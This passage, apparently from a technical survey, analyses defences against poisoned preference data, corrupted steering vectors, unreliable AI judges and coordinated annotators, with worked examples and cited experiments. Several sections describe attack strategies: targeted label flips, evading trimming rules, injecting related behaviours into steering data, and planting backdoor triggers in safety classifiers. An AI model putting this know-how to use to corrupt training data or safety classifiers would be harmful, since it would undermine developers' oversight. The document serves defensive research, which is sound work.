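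sᵢ = β‖Δφᵢ‖

Δφᵢ is the difference in features, so the score is the same whether or not the attacker has flipped the pair. Before training, Trim-K ranks all N pairs by score and removes the K highest, where K is an upper limit on the number of flips. It does not identify which pairs the attacker flipped.

The error this leaves has two parts. Let F be the average loss on the full clean dataset, F_G the average clean loss on the pairs that remain, and F̃_G the loss on those pairs with the attacker's labels. Adding and subtracting the gradient of F_G gives

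∇F̃_G − ∇F = (∇F_G − ∇F) + (∇F̃_G − ∇F_G)

The first bracket is the defence's own bias. It would be there without any attack, because the remaining pairs differ from the full dataset. The second is the surviving attack, which is the sum of the shifts from flipped pairs that escaped removal, divided by N − K. At most K flips escaped. None of them shifts the gradient by more than δ(K), the highest score among the remaining pairs. The surviving attack is therefore at most

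K δ(K) / (N − K)

Comparing the two averages bounds the bias. Removing K pairs raises each remaining pair's weight from 1/N to 1/(N − K) and reduces each removed pair's weight to 0. No pair's gradient is longer than its score, so the extra weight on the remaining pairs contributes at most Kδ(K)/N to the bias, and the loss of the removed pairs contributes at most the sum of the K highest scores divided by N.

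By the same calculation, the worst K flips shift the average gradient in ordinary DPO by at most the sum of the K highest scores divided by N. That quantity already appears in the bound on the bias, so the full worst-case bound for Trim-K is larger than the bound for no defence. Trimming can still help, because the actual bias may be much smaller than its bound, but the theorem doesn't prove that it does.

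An attacker who knows the trimming rule can use it to raise the corrupted share of the training data to K/(N − K). With 160,000 pairs and K = 48,000, such an attacker would leave the 48,000 highest-scoring pairs alone and flip 48,000 of the other 112,000. Trimming would then remove only unflipped pairs, raising the corrupted share from 30% to 43%. However, the flipped pairs would have less impact than the ones the attacker left alone.

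Soft-Trim-K keeps every pair but reduces the weight of the K highest-scoring ones. Among these, the pair of rank r gets the weight exp(−(K + 1 − r)/τ), where the temperature τ sets how steeply the weights fall. With K = 48,000 and τ = 20,000, the highest-scoring pair has a weight of 0.09, and the pair at rank 48,000 has a weight of almost 1.

Both methods also limit how far the final weights can be from those that clean DPO would give. For any length of training, the distance is at most the gradient error divided by the smallest curvature of the loss. This guarantee requires the weights to stay in a bounded region, and the curvature may be so small that the bound is loose. The researchers therefore also tried adding a penalty, (λ/2)‖θ − θ_ref‖², which keeps the weights near the reference model. The penalty increases the curvature by λ but adds bias.

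### Tests against coordinated flips

The published experiments on wDPO, R³M and Hölder-DPO used natural errors, synthetic noise or simulated careless annotators. Mandal and colleagues proved a bound against an adversary but have not tested their method on language models. rDPO, Dr. DPO and the two trimming methods have been compared directly under coordinated flips.

*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* reports a test on 160,000 training pairs from the Stanford Human Preferences data. The researchers flipped 30% of the labels. They call this a severe stress test, not an estimate of real attacks. The model was log-linear, with fixed features from a small text-embedding model, so training changed only a vector of 384 weights. They measured the KL divergence (0 for identical distributions) between the policy trained on clean data and each defended policy,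 over 100 candidate answers per prompt.

One attack flipped the pairs with the highest impact scores. The other used a greedy algorithm to choose flips that would push the model towards a target on the opposite side of the reference model from the clean solution. The "penalty" rows include the term that keeps the weights near those of the reference model, with the same strength throughout.

| Method | No attack | Random flips | Highest-impact flips | Targeted flips |
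|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| DPO with penalty | 0.069 | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trim-K | 0 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Trim-K with penalty | 0.069 | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| Soft-Trim-K | 0 | 0.037 | 0.064 | 0.320 |
| Soft-Trim-K with penalty | 0.069 | 0.089 | 0.093 | 0.123 |
| rDPO | 0 | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| Dr. DPO | about 0 | 0.082 | 0.423 | 1.066 |

Robustness to random errors did not carry over to coordinated ones. rDPO was the best method against random flips, but against the targeted attack it left the model nearly four times as far from the clean policy as undefended DPO did. Dr. DPO did almost as badly as rDPO. Both results fit the one-feature example, where these losses strengthen whichever answer has most of the labels.

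The fall from 0.155 to 0.018 is a best case for Trim-K, since the attacker flipped exactly the pairs that the rule removes. The remaining 0.018 is the defence's own bias, since removing those 48,000 pairs from clean data gave the same figure.

Against the targeted attack, Trim-K alone did worse than no defence. It removed only 42% of the flipped pairs, along with many honest ones. Most of the improvement came from the penalty, which lowered the divergence from 0.289 to 0.130 without trimming. Adding trimming lowered it by a further 9%, to 0.118. This gain depends on the scores, because removing the same number of pairs at random gave a worse result in all ten trials. But WDPO, a method designed for changes in the population of users or prompts, reached 0.103 without trimming. The targeted attack was not adapted to the defence, so an attacker who avoids the highest-scoring pairs might do more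 damage.

The zeros in the "no attack" column assume that the defender knows there is no attack and sets K to 0, but a real defender has to guess. In a further test on three datasets with a true attack of 20%, the researchers varied K and used the clean policy, which a real defender would not have, to choose the best value. For Trim-K without the penalty, the best K was zero in eight of nine runs. With the penalty, a large K usually helped a little.

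At small attack budgets, the defence could do more harm than the attack. The next table gives the divergence on 6,000 training pairs from each dataset, calculated over two candidate answers per prompt, so its figures are not comparable with those above.

| Labels flipped | Stanford: DPO / Trim-K with penalty | Anthropic: DPO / Trim-K with penalty | UltraFeedback: DPO / Trim-K with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
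| 5% | 0.015 / 0.030 | 0.015 / 0.039 | 0.010 / 0.024 |
| 10% | 0.035 / 0.034 | 0.034 / 0.048 | 0.024 / 0.027 |
| 20% | 0.076 / 0.038 | 0.083 / 0.066 | 0.049 / 0.029 |
| 30% | 0.110 / 0.039 | 0.120 / 0.071 | 0.071 / 0.030 |

With 5% of labels flipped, the defended model was at least twice as far from the clean policy as the undefended one. The defence clearly helped on all three datasets only when at least 20% of labels were flipped. Even then, DPO with the penalty but no trimming came within 0.004 of Trim-K in every case. A backdoor or an attack on a single target would also barely change the average divergence over ordinary prompts, so these experiments do not show whether trimming would stop either.

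The guarantees also apply only to models with fixed features, because in a neural network a ranking made at the start of training goes out of date. In a test on a tiny network with eight hidden units on top of fixed features, a targeted attack flipped 30% of the labels. Trimming with the penalty lowered the divergence from 0.141 to 0.115, and recomputing the scores every 500 steps lowered it to 0.106. Trimming without the penalty again did worse than no defence, with a divergence of 0.297 compared with 0.213.

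## Averaging around the centre of the data

Centre-based averaging weights examples by their position, whereas most of the rules in the last section used the plausibility of their labels. An example's gradient, its activations and its scores from several judges are each a list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per number. Instead of taking the ordinary mean of such points, a developer can use an estimate that gives points far from the centre less weight or none. This works only if the corrupted points lie in unusual positions.

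### Ten points in two dimensions

In a small example, eight honest points lie around the origin: (2, 0), (−2, 0), (0, 2), (0, −2), (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). Their mean is (0, 0). An attacker adds two points at (4, 4), so the poisoned fraction ε is 0.2 and the mean moves to (0.8, 0.8), a distance of 1.13.

The **coordinate-wise median** takes the median of each coordinate separately. The first coordinates, in order, are −2, −1, −1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 4 and 4. The middle two are 0 and 1, so the median is 0.5. The second coordinates have the same median, so the estimate is (0.5, 0.5), which is 0.71 from the origin.

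The **geometric median** is the point z with the smallest total distance to all the data points:

minimise Σ ‖xᵢ − z‖

Every point pulls on z with the same strength, however far away it is. The usual algorithm, Weiszfeld's, starts at the mean and repeatedly averages the points, weighting each by 1 divided by its distance from the current estimate. Here the first step moves the estimate from (0.80, 0.80) to (0.74, 0.74), and it settles at (0.61, 0.61), which is 0.86 from the origin. It would settle at the same place even if the corrupted points were at (400, 400).

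A short argument limits how far an attacker can move the geometric median. Suppose B of n points are corrupted and the geometric median lies a distance D from the honest mean. Let r be the honest points' average distance from their own mean. Going from the honest mean to the geometric median lengthens the distance to the honest points by at least D − 2r on average, and shortens the distance to each corrupted point by at most D. The geometric median has the smallest total distance, so (n − B)(D − 2r) cannot exceed BD, and therefore

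D ≤ 2r (1 + B/(n − 2B))

*Byzantine-Robust Optimization under (L₀, L₁)-Smoothness* (2026) proves this bound, which stays finite as long as fewer than half the points are corrupted.

**Median of means** splits the data into groups, averages each group and takes the coordinate-wise median of the group means. The result can depend heavily on the split. If the ten points are split into five pairs in which opposite honest points mostly cancel, the estimate can be (0, 0). Another split gives (1.5, 1), farther out than the ordinary mean. The method is designed for honest data with occasional extreme values, which spoil only a few groups.

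A **spectral filter** looks for a direction in which the data varies too much. The eight honest points have a variance of 1.5 in every direction. Adding the two corrupted points raises the variance along the diagonal to 6.3. The filter removes the points farthest out along that diagonal, which are the two corrupted ones, and measures the variance again. It is now 1.5, so the filter stops and returns the mean of the remaining points, (0, 0).

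The **Lee–Valiant estimator** comes from Lee and Valiant (2022), in *Optimal Sub-Gaussian Mean Estimation in Very High Dimensions*. It finds a rough centre c, sets aside the t points farthest from c, and returns

c + (1/n) Σ (xᵢ − c), summed over the points it kept

The method still divides by n, so it treats each discarded point as if it lay at c. Lee and Valiant compute c by median of means on a small part of the data, then leave that part out of the sum. Here it is simpler to set c to the coordinate-wise median of all ten points, (0.5, 0.5). With t = 2, the method discards both corrupted points and returns (0.1, 0.1).

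The table shows how far each estimate is from the honest mean for three positions of the corrupted points. The filter allows a variance of up to 2.95, a threshold set by the formula below.

| Estimate | Two points at (1.5, 1.5) | Two at (4, 4) | Two at (400, 400) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.42 | 1.13 | 113 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Geometric median | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
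| Spectral filter | 0.42 | 0 | 0 |
| Lee–Valiant, t = 2 | 0.85 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

When the corrupted points lie among the honest ones, no method does better than the ordinary mean. The filter measures a variance of only 1.9, so it removes nothing. Lee–Valiant discards two honest points on the far side, which increases the attacker's effect, much as trimming the worst-fitting preference pairs did.

### Thousands of dimensions

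With a variance of 1 in each of d dimensions, corrupted points can lie about √d from the centre and still blend in, as noted earlier. If d is 4,096, a common number of activations in a layer of a language model, that distance is 64. An attacker can put 5% of the points at (1, 1, …, 1), which is 64 from the centre but only one standard deviation out in each coordinate. This moves the mean by 0.05 × 64, or 3.2.

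The two medians do no better. The coordinate-wise median moves by 0.066 in each coordinate, the figure found earlier for a single median, and 4,096 such shifts add up to a distance of 0.066 × 64 = 4.2. For the geometric median, the corrupted points pull in one direction with total strength ε. If the estimate moves a distance s, each honest point pulls it back with a strength of about s/√(d + s²). The forces balance at

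s = ε√d / √(1 − 2ε)

which is 3.4 here. Both medians protect against points at enormous distances, but their worst error is of order ε√d.

Extreme points can also occur without an attacker. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared the mean and geometric median of activations in 19 models. The two averages agreed closely in 15. In the other four, a few tokens with huge activations made the mean 1.7 to 5.5 times as long as the geometric median.

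Krum and MultiKrum, designed for training spread over many computers, score each vector by its distance to its neighbours instead of to a centre. The score is the vector's mean squared distance to the n − f vectors nearest to it (including itself), where n is the number of vectors and f is the number of corrupted ones the developer allows for. Krum returns the vector with the lowest score, while MultiKrum averages the m lowest-scoring ones. Practitioners have long preferred MultiKrum, but *Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026) gave the first proof that it is robust. The paper measures robustness by dividing the worst possible squared error by the honest vectors' mean squared distance from their own mean. With 5 corrupted vectors among 100, no method can guarantee a ratio below 0.056. The paper's bounds put MultiKrum's ratio between 0.22 and 1.9 when it keeps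 95 vectors, and Krum's between 1.1 and 6.2. For honest data with variance 1 in each of d dimensions, the divisor is about d, so this guarantee also allows an error that grows with √d.

### Filters and the data they need

Spectral filtering can avoid the factor √d because a group of points that moves the mean far must also add a lot of variance in one direction. If a fraction ε of the points is displaced from the centre by v, those points move the mean by ε‖v‖ and add ε(1 − ε)‖v‖² to the variance along v. The attack at (1, 1, …, 1) adds about 195 to a variance that should be 1. To keep the total below 2, the attacker would have to bring the points within 4.7 of the centre, where they would move the mean by just over 0.2.

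That shift is roughly √ε, and Bahng and Zhang give a guarantee of this order whenever the honest variance is below a known limit in every direction. No method can do better without further assumptions. For example, honest data with a fraction ε of its points at 1/√ε and the rest at 0 has a mean of √ε and a variance below 1, but an attacker who replaces the nonzero points with zeros leaves only zeros. For normally distributed honest data, the guarantee improves to order ε. Computer scientists including Ilias Diakonikolas and Daniel Kane developed the first efficient methods with nearly this accuracy around 2016. Earlier methods either had errors of order ε√d or took time exponential in d.

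The guarantees require on the order of d/ε² data points, according to *Robust High-Dimensional Mean Estimation With Low Data Size, an Empirical Study* (Anderson and Phillips, 2025). With d = 4,096 and ε = 0.05, that is about 1.6 million points. With fewer, even the mean of the unpoisoned points alone has a larger error than the guarantee allows.

A standard filter can also fail outright on small datasets. It treats the data as corrupted if the largest variance in any direction exceeds

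1 + 3τ log(1/τ)

where τ is the developer's upper limit on ε and the honest variance is 1. (For the ten points, with τ = 0.2 and an honest variance of 1.5, this gives the 2.95 used above.) With 500 honest points in 500 dimensions, however, chance alone produces a direction with a variance of about 4. The filter therefore keeps removing points until hardly any remain. In Anderson and Phillips's test with 10% corruption, its error was 13.5, compared with 2.5 for the ordinary mean. Adding a term for √(d/n) to the threshold lowered the error to 1.07, about what the honest points alone would give.

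In tests on normal data with a tight corrupted cluster about √d from the centre, the two medians, the trimmed mean and a simplified Lee–Valiant estimator did about as badly as the ordinary mean or worse. Median of means with ten groups did surprisingly well, probably because the corrupted points sat together in one or two groups, which a developer cannot count on. If the corrupted points had been spread at random, every group of 50 would have contained about five of them, and all the group means would have moved together.

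The ranking changed on real language-model data. The researchers collected 400 sentences in which "field" meant a piece of land, took the word's embedding (the vector a model uses to represent it) from four language models, and replaced some with embeddings of "field" as a branch of study. The simplified Lee–Valiant estimator and quantum entropy scoring were now among the best. Quantum entropy scoring is a filter that scores points on many high-variance directions at once, but it needed a cap on how many points it could remove. The adjusted spectral filter failed badly because it depends on knowing how clean data varies.

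Filters can also search training data for backdoors. A method called spectral signatures computes a network's internal representation of each example and flags outliers along the directions of highest variance. Bahng and Zhang note that the method fails if training on the poisoned examples has already made the network represent them like clean ones.

### Steering directions learned from corrupted pairs

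The most direct test of these averages on language-model activations comes from Anderson, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering*. Steering changes a model's behaviour while it runs. The developer collects pairs of answers, one showing a behaviour and one not, and records the model's activations at one layer for each. The steering vector is the difference between the two class means:

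v = μ₊ − μ₋

Adding v to the activations makes the behaviour more likely, and subtracting it makes it less likely.

The study tested steering on six safety-relevant behaviours, including power-seeking, survival instinct and resistance to correction, in three open models with 3 to 7 billion parameters. Each behaviour had 800 training pairs and 200 test pairs. The researchers corrupted up to 40% of the training pairs in three ways, repeated each experiment three times, and measured how much steering raised the score of the answer showing the behaviour. Steering mostly withstood corruption of 10–20%, but the damage could become severe beyond that.

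Arithmetic explains much of the pattern. In the first kind of corruption, the researchers replaced a share ε of the pairs with strings of random characters. Random text moves both class means towards the same point, so the difference between them shrinks from v to (1 − ε)v. Its direction hardly changes, and even 40% corruption usually had little effect. In the second kind, they swapped the two answers in a share ε of the pairs, which shrinks the difference to (1 − 2ε)v, a fifth of its original length at 40% corruption. They had chosen the steering strength using clean data and kept it fixed, so a developer who retuned it could recover most of the loss.

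The third kind of corruption was coordinated, replacing some of the original pairs with pairs for a different behaviour. It did the most harm because it changes the vector's direction. If w is the vector for the injected behaviour, the result is (1 − ε)v + εw. The steering vectors for cooperation with other AIs and resistance to correction had a cosine similarity of −0.67, so steering towards the first normally suppresses the second. If the two vectors have equal length and 30% of the pairs are corrupted, the mixture is only 24 degrees from v and keeps half of its effect along v, but the suppression of the second behaviour falls from 0.67 to 0.17. In the experiments with such opposed behaviours, the intended behaviour weakened and the model usually shifted towards the injected one, although in some cases on the two larger models the injected behaviour did not increase.

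General ability changed little on a small test of 100 multiple-choice questions, so a developer who ran only ordinary benchmarks could miss the attack.

Replacing both class means with Lee–Valiant estimates usually repaired the damage. Anderson and colleagues describe the method as softer than the original rule. It finds a central region, reduces the weight of points outside it according to their distance, and averages again. With random text, the result matched the clean-data result up to 30% corruption. With swapped answers, it came close at every corruption level except the highest. The method also removed most of the effect of injected behaviours that opposed the intended one, and it barely reduced performance on clean data.

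Most of the other robust means performed almost the same as the ordinary mean. Quantum entropy scoring, which had worked well on the word "field", often found no outliers at all. Median of means did not help, as expected when corrupted pairs are spread across all the groups. The researchers also tried taking the difference within each pair and then a robust mean of the differences, but this generally worked less well. They attribute the poor results to the activation data not being normally distributed and to having too few examples relative to the number of dimensions. However, a training set ten times larger, with 8,068 pairs, gave similar results.

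Contamination from behaviours with similar steering vectors remained difficult to correct. The vectors for power-seeking and wealth-seeking have a cosine similarity of 0.77, and examples of the two behaviours overlap. When power-seeking pairs contaminated the wealth-seeking data, the Lee–Valiant estimator produced a vector closer to power-seeking than the ordinary mean did. It apparently treated clean examples as outliers, as it did in the ten-point example when the corrupted points lay inside the cloud. An attacker who wants a subtle change would choose a closely related behaviour.

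Lee and Valiant's theorem gives little reason to trust the method here. It covers data with occasional extreme values but no attacker, and its constants require tens of billions of examples even for modest accuracy. The method's success with 800 pairs is an experimental finding about these datasets.

### From steering to classification

Some activation classifiers use the same difference of means. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025), for example, describes a probe that detects whether a model is being tested. The probe's direction is the mean activation in test settings minus the mean in deployment. A safety classifier like this would compute v from harmful and harmless examples and flag any text whose activations fall on the harmful side of the midpoint between the two means.

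Anderson and colleagues measured steering, but the same corruption can affect a classifier differently. Swapping the labels of representative pairs shortens v, which affects steering, but leaves its direction and the midpoint unchanged, so the classifier's verdicts stay the same. Random text hardly affects steering, but it pulls both means towards itself. This can move the midpoint and change verdicts, unless the developer sets the threshold on clean data. Coordinated examples change the direction of v, which would harm both steering and classification.

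A difference of means should also make a backdoor harder to plant. An attacker could backdoor the earlier toy classifier, which was trained by logistic regression, with a fixed number of texts containing the trigger at any dataset size. Suppose the classifier uses a difference of means, and the attacker puts 10 harmful texts with the trigger among 400 examples labelled harmless. The trigger feature averages 10/400 in that class and 0 in the other, so its weight is −0.025. Among 40,000 examples, the weight would be −0.00025. The attacker therefore needs to poison a fixed share of the class. Probes that developers train by minimising a loss, like those of Cunningham and colleagues, do not have this protection.

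No published study appears to have tested robust means on a poisoned safety classifier. The closest work concerns tools that explain what a network has learned. *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* (2021) showed that subtle changes to the examples of a concept can mislead linear probes on activations. In *Concept activation vectors* (2025), Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues found that these vectors depend strongly on the examples chosen to represent the absence of the concept, and built an attack that exploits this. For a safety classifier, those would be the harmless examples, which developers often gather from many sources.

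An attacker may not need wrong labels. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) reports a test on ten concepts in which about 90% of the examples came from one group of topics. The score of a mean-based steering method fell from 0.565 to 0.306 because its vector pointed mostly towards the topic. A robust average would not help, since the skewed examples are the majority and lie at the centre of the data. Removing the directions in which examples vary regardless of the concept kept the score at 0.543.

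### Averaging the scores of several AI judges

Developers increasingly use language models to label preference data, and some average the scores of several such judges. *RoPoLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, 2026) replaces that average with the geometric median. In most of its tests, each judge rates an answer on four or five qualities, so the dimension d is small and the factor √d is at most about 2.2. The geometric median therefore suits judges' scores much better than vectors of thousands of activations.

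When a real judge's output is malformed, the software that reads it may record a zero for every quality. This happened in about 0.6% of cases on one benchmark and 3.4% on another, where the rate for the smallest judge reached 33%.

Suppose an answer's correct scores on two qualities are (2.5, 2.5). Two honest judges give (2, 2) and (3, 3), and a corrupted one gives (0, 5). The ordinary mean is off by 1.18, the coordinate-wise median by 0.71 and the geometric median by 0.41. The corrupted judge's scores are each possible, but as a pair they lie far from what the other two judges gave.

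The researchers tested panels of three judges, corrupting each judge's scores independently at rates up to 50%. In the most informative test, they set the rating for each quality in a corrupted score to the bottom or top of the scale at random. With 30% of scores corrupted, a panel totalling 38 billion parameters had a typical error of 1.18 with the geometric median and 1.45 with the mean. A single judge with 675 billion parameters had an error of 1.55 at the same corruption rate, but there were no other judges' scores to offset its corrupted ones. On clean data, the geometric median raised the error by at most 6.4%, and typically by 0.9%.

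Acharya and colleagues report their largest gain, a 540-fold reduction in error, when corrupted scores could fall far outside the permitted range. A range check would catch most such scores. Even the geometric median's error in that test was 9.2 on a scale from 0 to 4, so neither average was usable. When corrupted judges gave all zeros or inverted the correct scores, the two averages differed little.

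With three judges, the geometric median can resist only one bad score at a time. At a corruption rate of 30%, two or more of the three scores will be bad in 22% of cases, even if the judges fail independently. Real judges do not, and their scores had correlations of about 0.5 to 0.7. The researchers estimate that three of them are equivalent to only about 1.5 independent judges. An answer written to fool one judge may well fool the others, and the geometric median will then be close to their bad scores.

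## Voting among annotators and among separately trained models

Human labellers, like AI judges, can make correlated errors, and on a larger scale, because one person can supply thousands of labels and a group of people or accounts can coordinate.

Gmail's spam filter has faced such groups for years. It learns partly from users who click "Report Spam" on junk and "Not Spam" on good mail, as Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen of Google explain in *The War Against Spam*. In *Attacks against machine learning*, Bursztein (2018), who led Google's anti-abuse research team, reports that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly mark huge amounts of spam as "not spam" to mislead the filter. He describes at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018 but gives no figure for how far they shifted the filter. Each false report looks like one user's mistake, so limiting the weight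 of single examples would do little against thousands of them.

### Limits for each contributor

Bursztein advises developers to prevent a small group of users or IP addresses from supplying a large fraction of the training data. Developers can cap the number of examples per user, or give each further example from the same user less weight. Suppose a person's first label counts fully, the second counts half, and the nth counts 1/n. Someone who supplies 5,000 labels then has a total weight of 9.1, only about twice that of someone who supplies 50.

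Fake accounts defeat this limit. If the same person spreads the 5,000 labels over 100 accounts, the labels' total weight rises from 9.1 to 450. Bursztein acknowledges that limits on accounts and IP addresses have contributed to a black market in both. Taylor and colleagues describe spammers who opened thousands of email accounts by getting other people to solve the CAPTCHAs, the puzzles meant to keep out automated programs.

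Spammers also hijack real users' accounts, but the accounts' coordinated behaviour can reveal them. In *Spam or ham?*, Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues (2011) studied four months of votes at a large webmail provider, where bots were voting "not spam" from compromised accounts. Their method clustered accounts instead of judging each one alone, and found 1.1 million that were probably compromised, with a false-positive rate of 0.17%.

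Per-person limits therefore work best when the developer knows who the contributors are, as with paid annotators, and worst with open voting, such as the Reddit votes behind the Stanford preference data.

Bursztein also recommends comparing each new classifier with its predecessor on the same traffic and launching it only if it passes a curated test set. Both checks can reveal a general shift but will usually miss a backdoor.

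### Bounding one person's effect on a score

A cap on labels does not protect an item that hardly anyone rates. If only one person rates an answer, the mean and the median both equal that person's rating. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Sparse Voting*, therefore limit each person's effect on the result directly. Their requirement, **L-Lipschitz resilience**, is that removing any one person's ratings changes no item's score by more than L:

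|score with the person − score without the person| ≤ L

F attackers can then move a score by at most F × L. The median does not meet this requirement even with thousands of raters. If half of them rate an item 0 and half rate it 5, one more rating decides whether the median is 0 or 5.

The **quadratically regularized median** does meet it. If θₙ is person n's rating, the item's score is the z that minimises

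z²/(2L) + Σ |z − θₙ|

Each person pulls the score z towards their own rating with a strength of at most 1, while the first term pulls it back towards 0 with a strength of z/L. One extra person can therefore move z by at most L. With L = 0.1, 30 honest people who all rate an item 3 produce a score of exactly 3. Five attackers lower that score to 2.5, whether they rate the item −10 or −1,000. A lone attacker who gives 1,000 to an item that nobody else has rated raises its score only to 0.1.

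The drawback is that a small group of honest people also has little influence on the score. Ten people who all give 3 produce a score of only 1. The developer must therefore choose the zero point so that 0 is a safe score for an item with few ratings.

Allouah and colleagues also define a **Lipschitz-robustified mean**. It clips each rating to within LN/4 of a regularized median, where N is the number of raters, and then averages the clipped ratings. The permitted range can widen as N grows because each rating's share of the average shrinks. If all ratings lie between −5 and 5 and L is 0.1, the result equals the ordinary mean with at least 400 raters.

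### When each person rates only a few items

Some people rate harshly and others generously. One way to correct for this is to rescale each person's ratings to run from 0 to 1 and then take the median for each item. Allouah and colleagues prove that this method can fail when each person rates few items, even if everyone is honest and agrees.

Suppose 100 items have true scores from 1 to 100, and each person rates item 1, item 2 and one other. After rescaling, that other item always gets 1, whether its true score is 3 or 100. Items 3 to 100 therefore all have the same median, however many people take part. The theorem covers a broad class of methods that rescale each person's ratings without using anyone else's, including standardising by mean and standard deviation.

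The Mehestan algorithm compares people on the items they have both rated. Someone who rated items 1, 2 and 3 puts item 2 at 0.5 after rescaling, while someone who rated items 1, 2 and 100 puts it at 1/99. To make the two agree, the second person's scale must be stretched by a factor of 49.5. This puts item 3 at 1 and item 100 at 49.5, in proportion to their true distances from item 1.

Attackers could exploit such comparisons to distort honest people's scales. Mehestan therefore uses the robustified mean to combine the proposed adjustments and the regularized median to combine the adjusted ratings.

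The guarantee that Mehestan recovers scores on which everyone agrees requires many raters. Each item needs more than

(8/L) × (largest difference between true scores / smallest nonzero difference)²

With true scores from 1 to 5 in whole steps and L = 0.1, that is 1,280 raters per item, far more than the number of labels per answer in most preference datasets. A smaller L gives stronger protection but raises the number of raters in proportion to 1/L. Any two people must also have rated at least two of the same items and given them different ratings.

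Simulations with 150 voters and 300 items were more encouraging. Mehestan recovered the true scores once voters rated enough items, and setting L to 0.1 made it more tolerant of attackers with little downside. But when ratings were sparsest, rescaling and taking the median worked better, because too few voters had rated the same items.

### Labellers who want a particular result

A labeller may distort a reward model without meaning to sabotage it. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) study labellers who misreport their preferences to make the chatbot suit their own taste.

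In one of the researchers' examples, the developer adds up the values that two labellers place on each answer. Answer a is worth ½ to each labeller, while answer b is worth ¾ to Labeller 1 and nothing to Labeller 2. If both report honestly, a wins by 1 to ¾. If Labeller 1 reports that a is worthless, a's total falls to ½ and b wins. The researchers prove that a single dishonest labeller can make the result of an existing method almost arbitrarily bad.

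A method is **strategyproof** if no labeller can gain by misreporting. With k labellers, any perfectly strategyproof method achieves, in the worst case, at most 1/k of the best possible average satisfaction, or 1% with 100 labellers. The proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from voting theory, which implies that a strategyproof voting rule with at least three possible outcomes must always follow the same voter.

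Kleine Buening and colleagues therefore settle for a method that leaves labellers little to gain from misreporting their preferences, the Pessimistic Median of MLEs. For each labeller, it computes a maximum likelihood estimate (MLE), the set of reward weights that makes that labeller's choices most probable. It then takes the median of each weight across labellers and chooses the chatbot behaviour with the best worst-case reward, given the uncertainty in the estimates.

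Suppose 30 of 100 labellers give a feature such as humour a weight of 1, and the other 70 give it −0.1. The mean is 0.23 and the median is −0.1. If the 30 all claim a weight of 100 instead, the mean rises to about 30 but the median stays the same. However, using the median penalises humour even though the mean of the honest weights is positive. This lowers average satisfaction somewhat, because the median ignores how strongly a minority feels.

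Apart from constants and logarithms, the paper's bound on the total loss is

√(d/k) + k√(d/n)

where d is the number of features and n the number of comparisons per labeller, and a further factor in the second term depends on how well the comparisons cover the best behaviour. The first term is supposed to cover the gap between median and mean, and it vanishes as k grows. The proof assumes only that extreme preferences are rare, which is not enough. In the humour example, the gap stays at 0.33 however many labellers join in the same proportions. The bound needs a population whose median and mean agree, such as a symmetric one.

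The second term comes from estimating each labeller's weights. If the number of labellers doubles, each must supply four times as many comparisons to keep this term constant, even if they all have the same preferences.

The results also assume that rewards are a weighted sum of known features and that the chatbot can adjust each feature independently. The paper is purely theoretical, so the size of the loss in a real reward model is unknown.

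### Near-duplicate answers

Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) show in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* that adding near-copies of an answer can change what a reward model learns, even when annotators label every pair honestly. The standard method ranks answers by their average win rate against the other answers in the data, so the ranking depends on which other answers are included. An attacker may therefore be able to manipulate the model without false labels or fake accounts.

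Suppose annotators prefer A to B 60% of the time, B to C 70% and C to A 60%, a cycle that can arise when tastes differ. If every pair appears equally often, B has the highest average win rate, 55%, and C the lowest, 45%. An attacker who favours C adds two near-copies of A, which C usually beats. C's average rises to 52.5% and B's falls to 47.5%, so C now ranks first.

Procaccia and colleagues propose weighting each answer by the share of the space of possible answers that is closer to it than to any other answer in the data. In their example, answers at three corners of a square have weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. When a near-copy of the third answer is added, it takes most of that answer's weight, and the two have a combined weight of 0.42. Each comparison is weighted in proportion to the product of its two answers' weights. The researchers prove that, with this weighting, adding a sufficiently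 close copy of an answer hardly changes the rewards.

They tested the method on descriptions of Paris written by GPT-4o mini, using a language model to stand in for annotators with different tastes. Adding near-copies of descriptions changed the topic that the standard method rewarded most from romance to art, but the weighted method's rewards stayed roughly the same.

The weighting is vulnerable to poisoning because it favours unusual answers. If an attacker adds one answer at the empty fourth corner of the square, it gets a quarter of the total weight, whereas centre-based averaging would treat it as an outlier and reduce its influence. An attacker could also write paraphrases that lie far apart in the space of answers, so that they no longer share one answer's weight. The proof also assumes many comparisons between every pair of answers, but a typical dataset compares each answer only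 once.

### Partition voting

Developers can also hold a vote among models instead of people. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) divides the training data into non-overlapping parts, trains a separate model on each and takes the majority verdict. A fixed formula called a hash function assigns each example to a part using only the example itself. An injected example therefore lands in one part and cannot move any other example to a different part. If training is also deterministic, with a fixed order and random seed, the injected example can change only one model.

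Suppose a models vote "harmful" and b vote "harmless", with a larger than b. K injected examples reach at most K models, and each vote they switch reduces the margin by 2. The verdict is therefore safe if

a − b > 2K

The proof holds whatever the attacker writes and however the models learn. Deleting an example also affects only one part. Editing an example counts as a deletion plus an injection, because the edited version may be assigned to a different part. A label flip affects only one part if the hash function ignores the label.

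Suppose a developer has 33,000 training examples for a safety classifier and wants protection against 32 injected ones, since a few dozen were enough to plant a backdoor in earlier experiments. The vote margin must exceed 64, so the developer needs at least 65 models, each trained on about 500 examples. With 65 models, the guarantee covers only unanimous verdicts. With 81 models trained on about 407 examples each, it also covers verdicts with up to eight dissenting votes.

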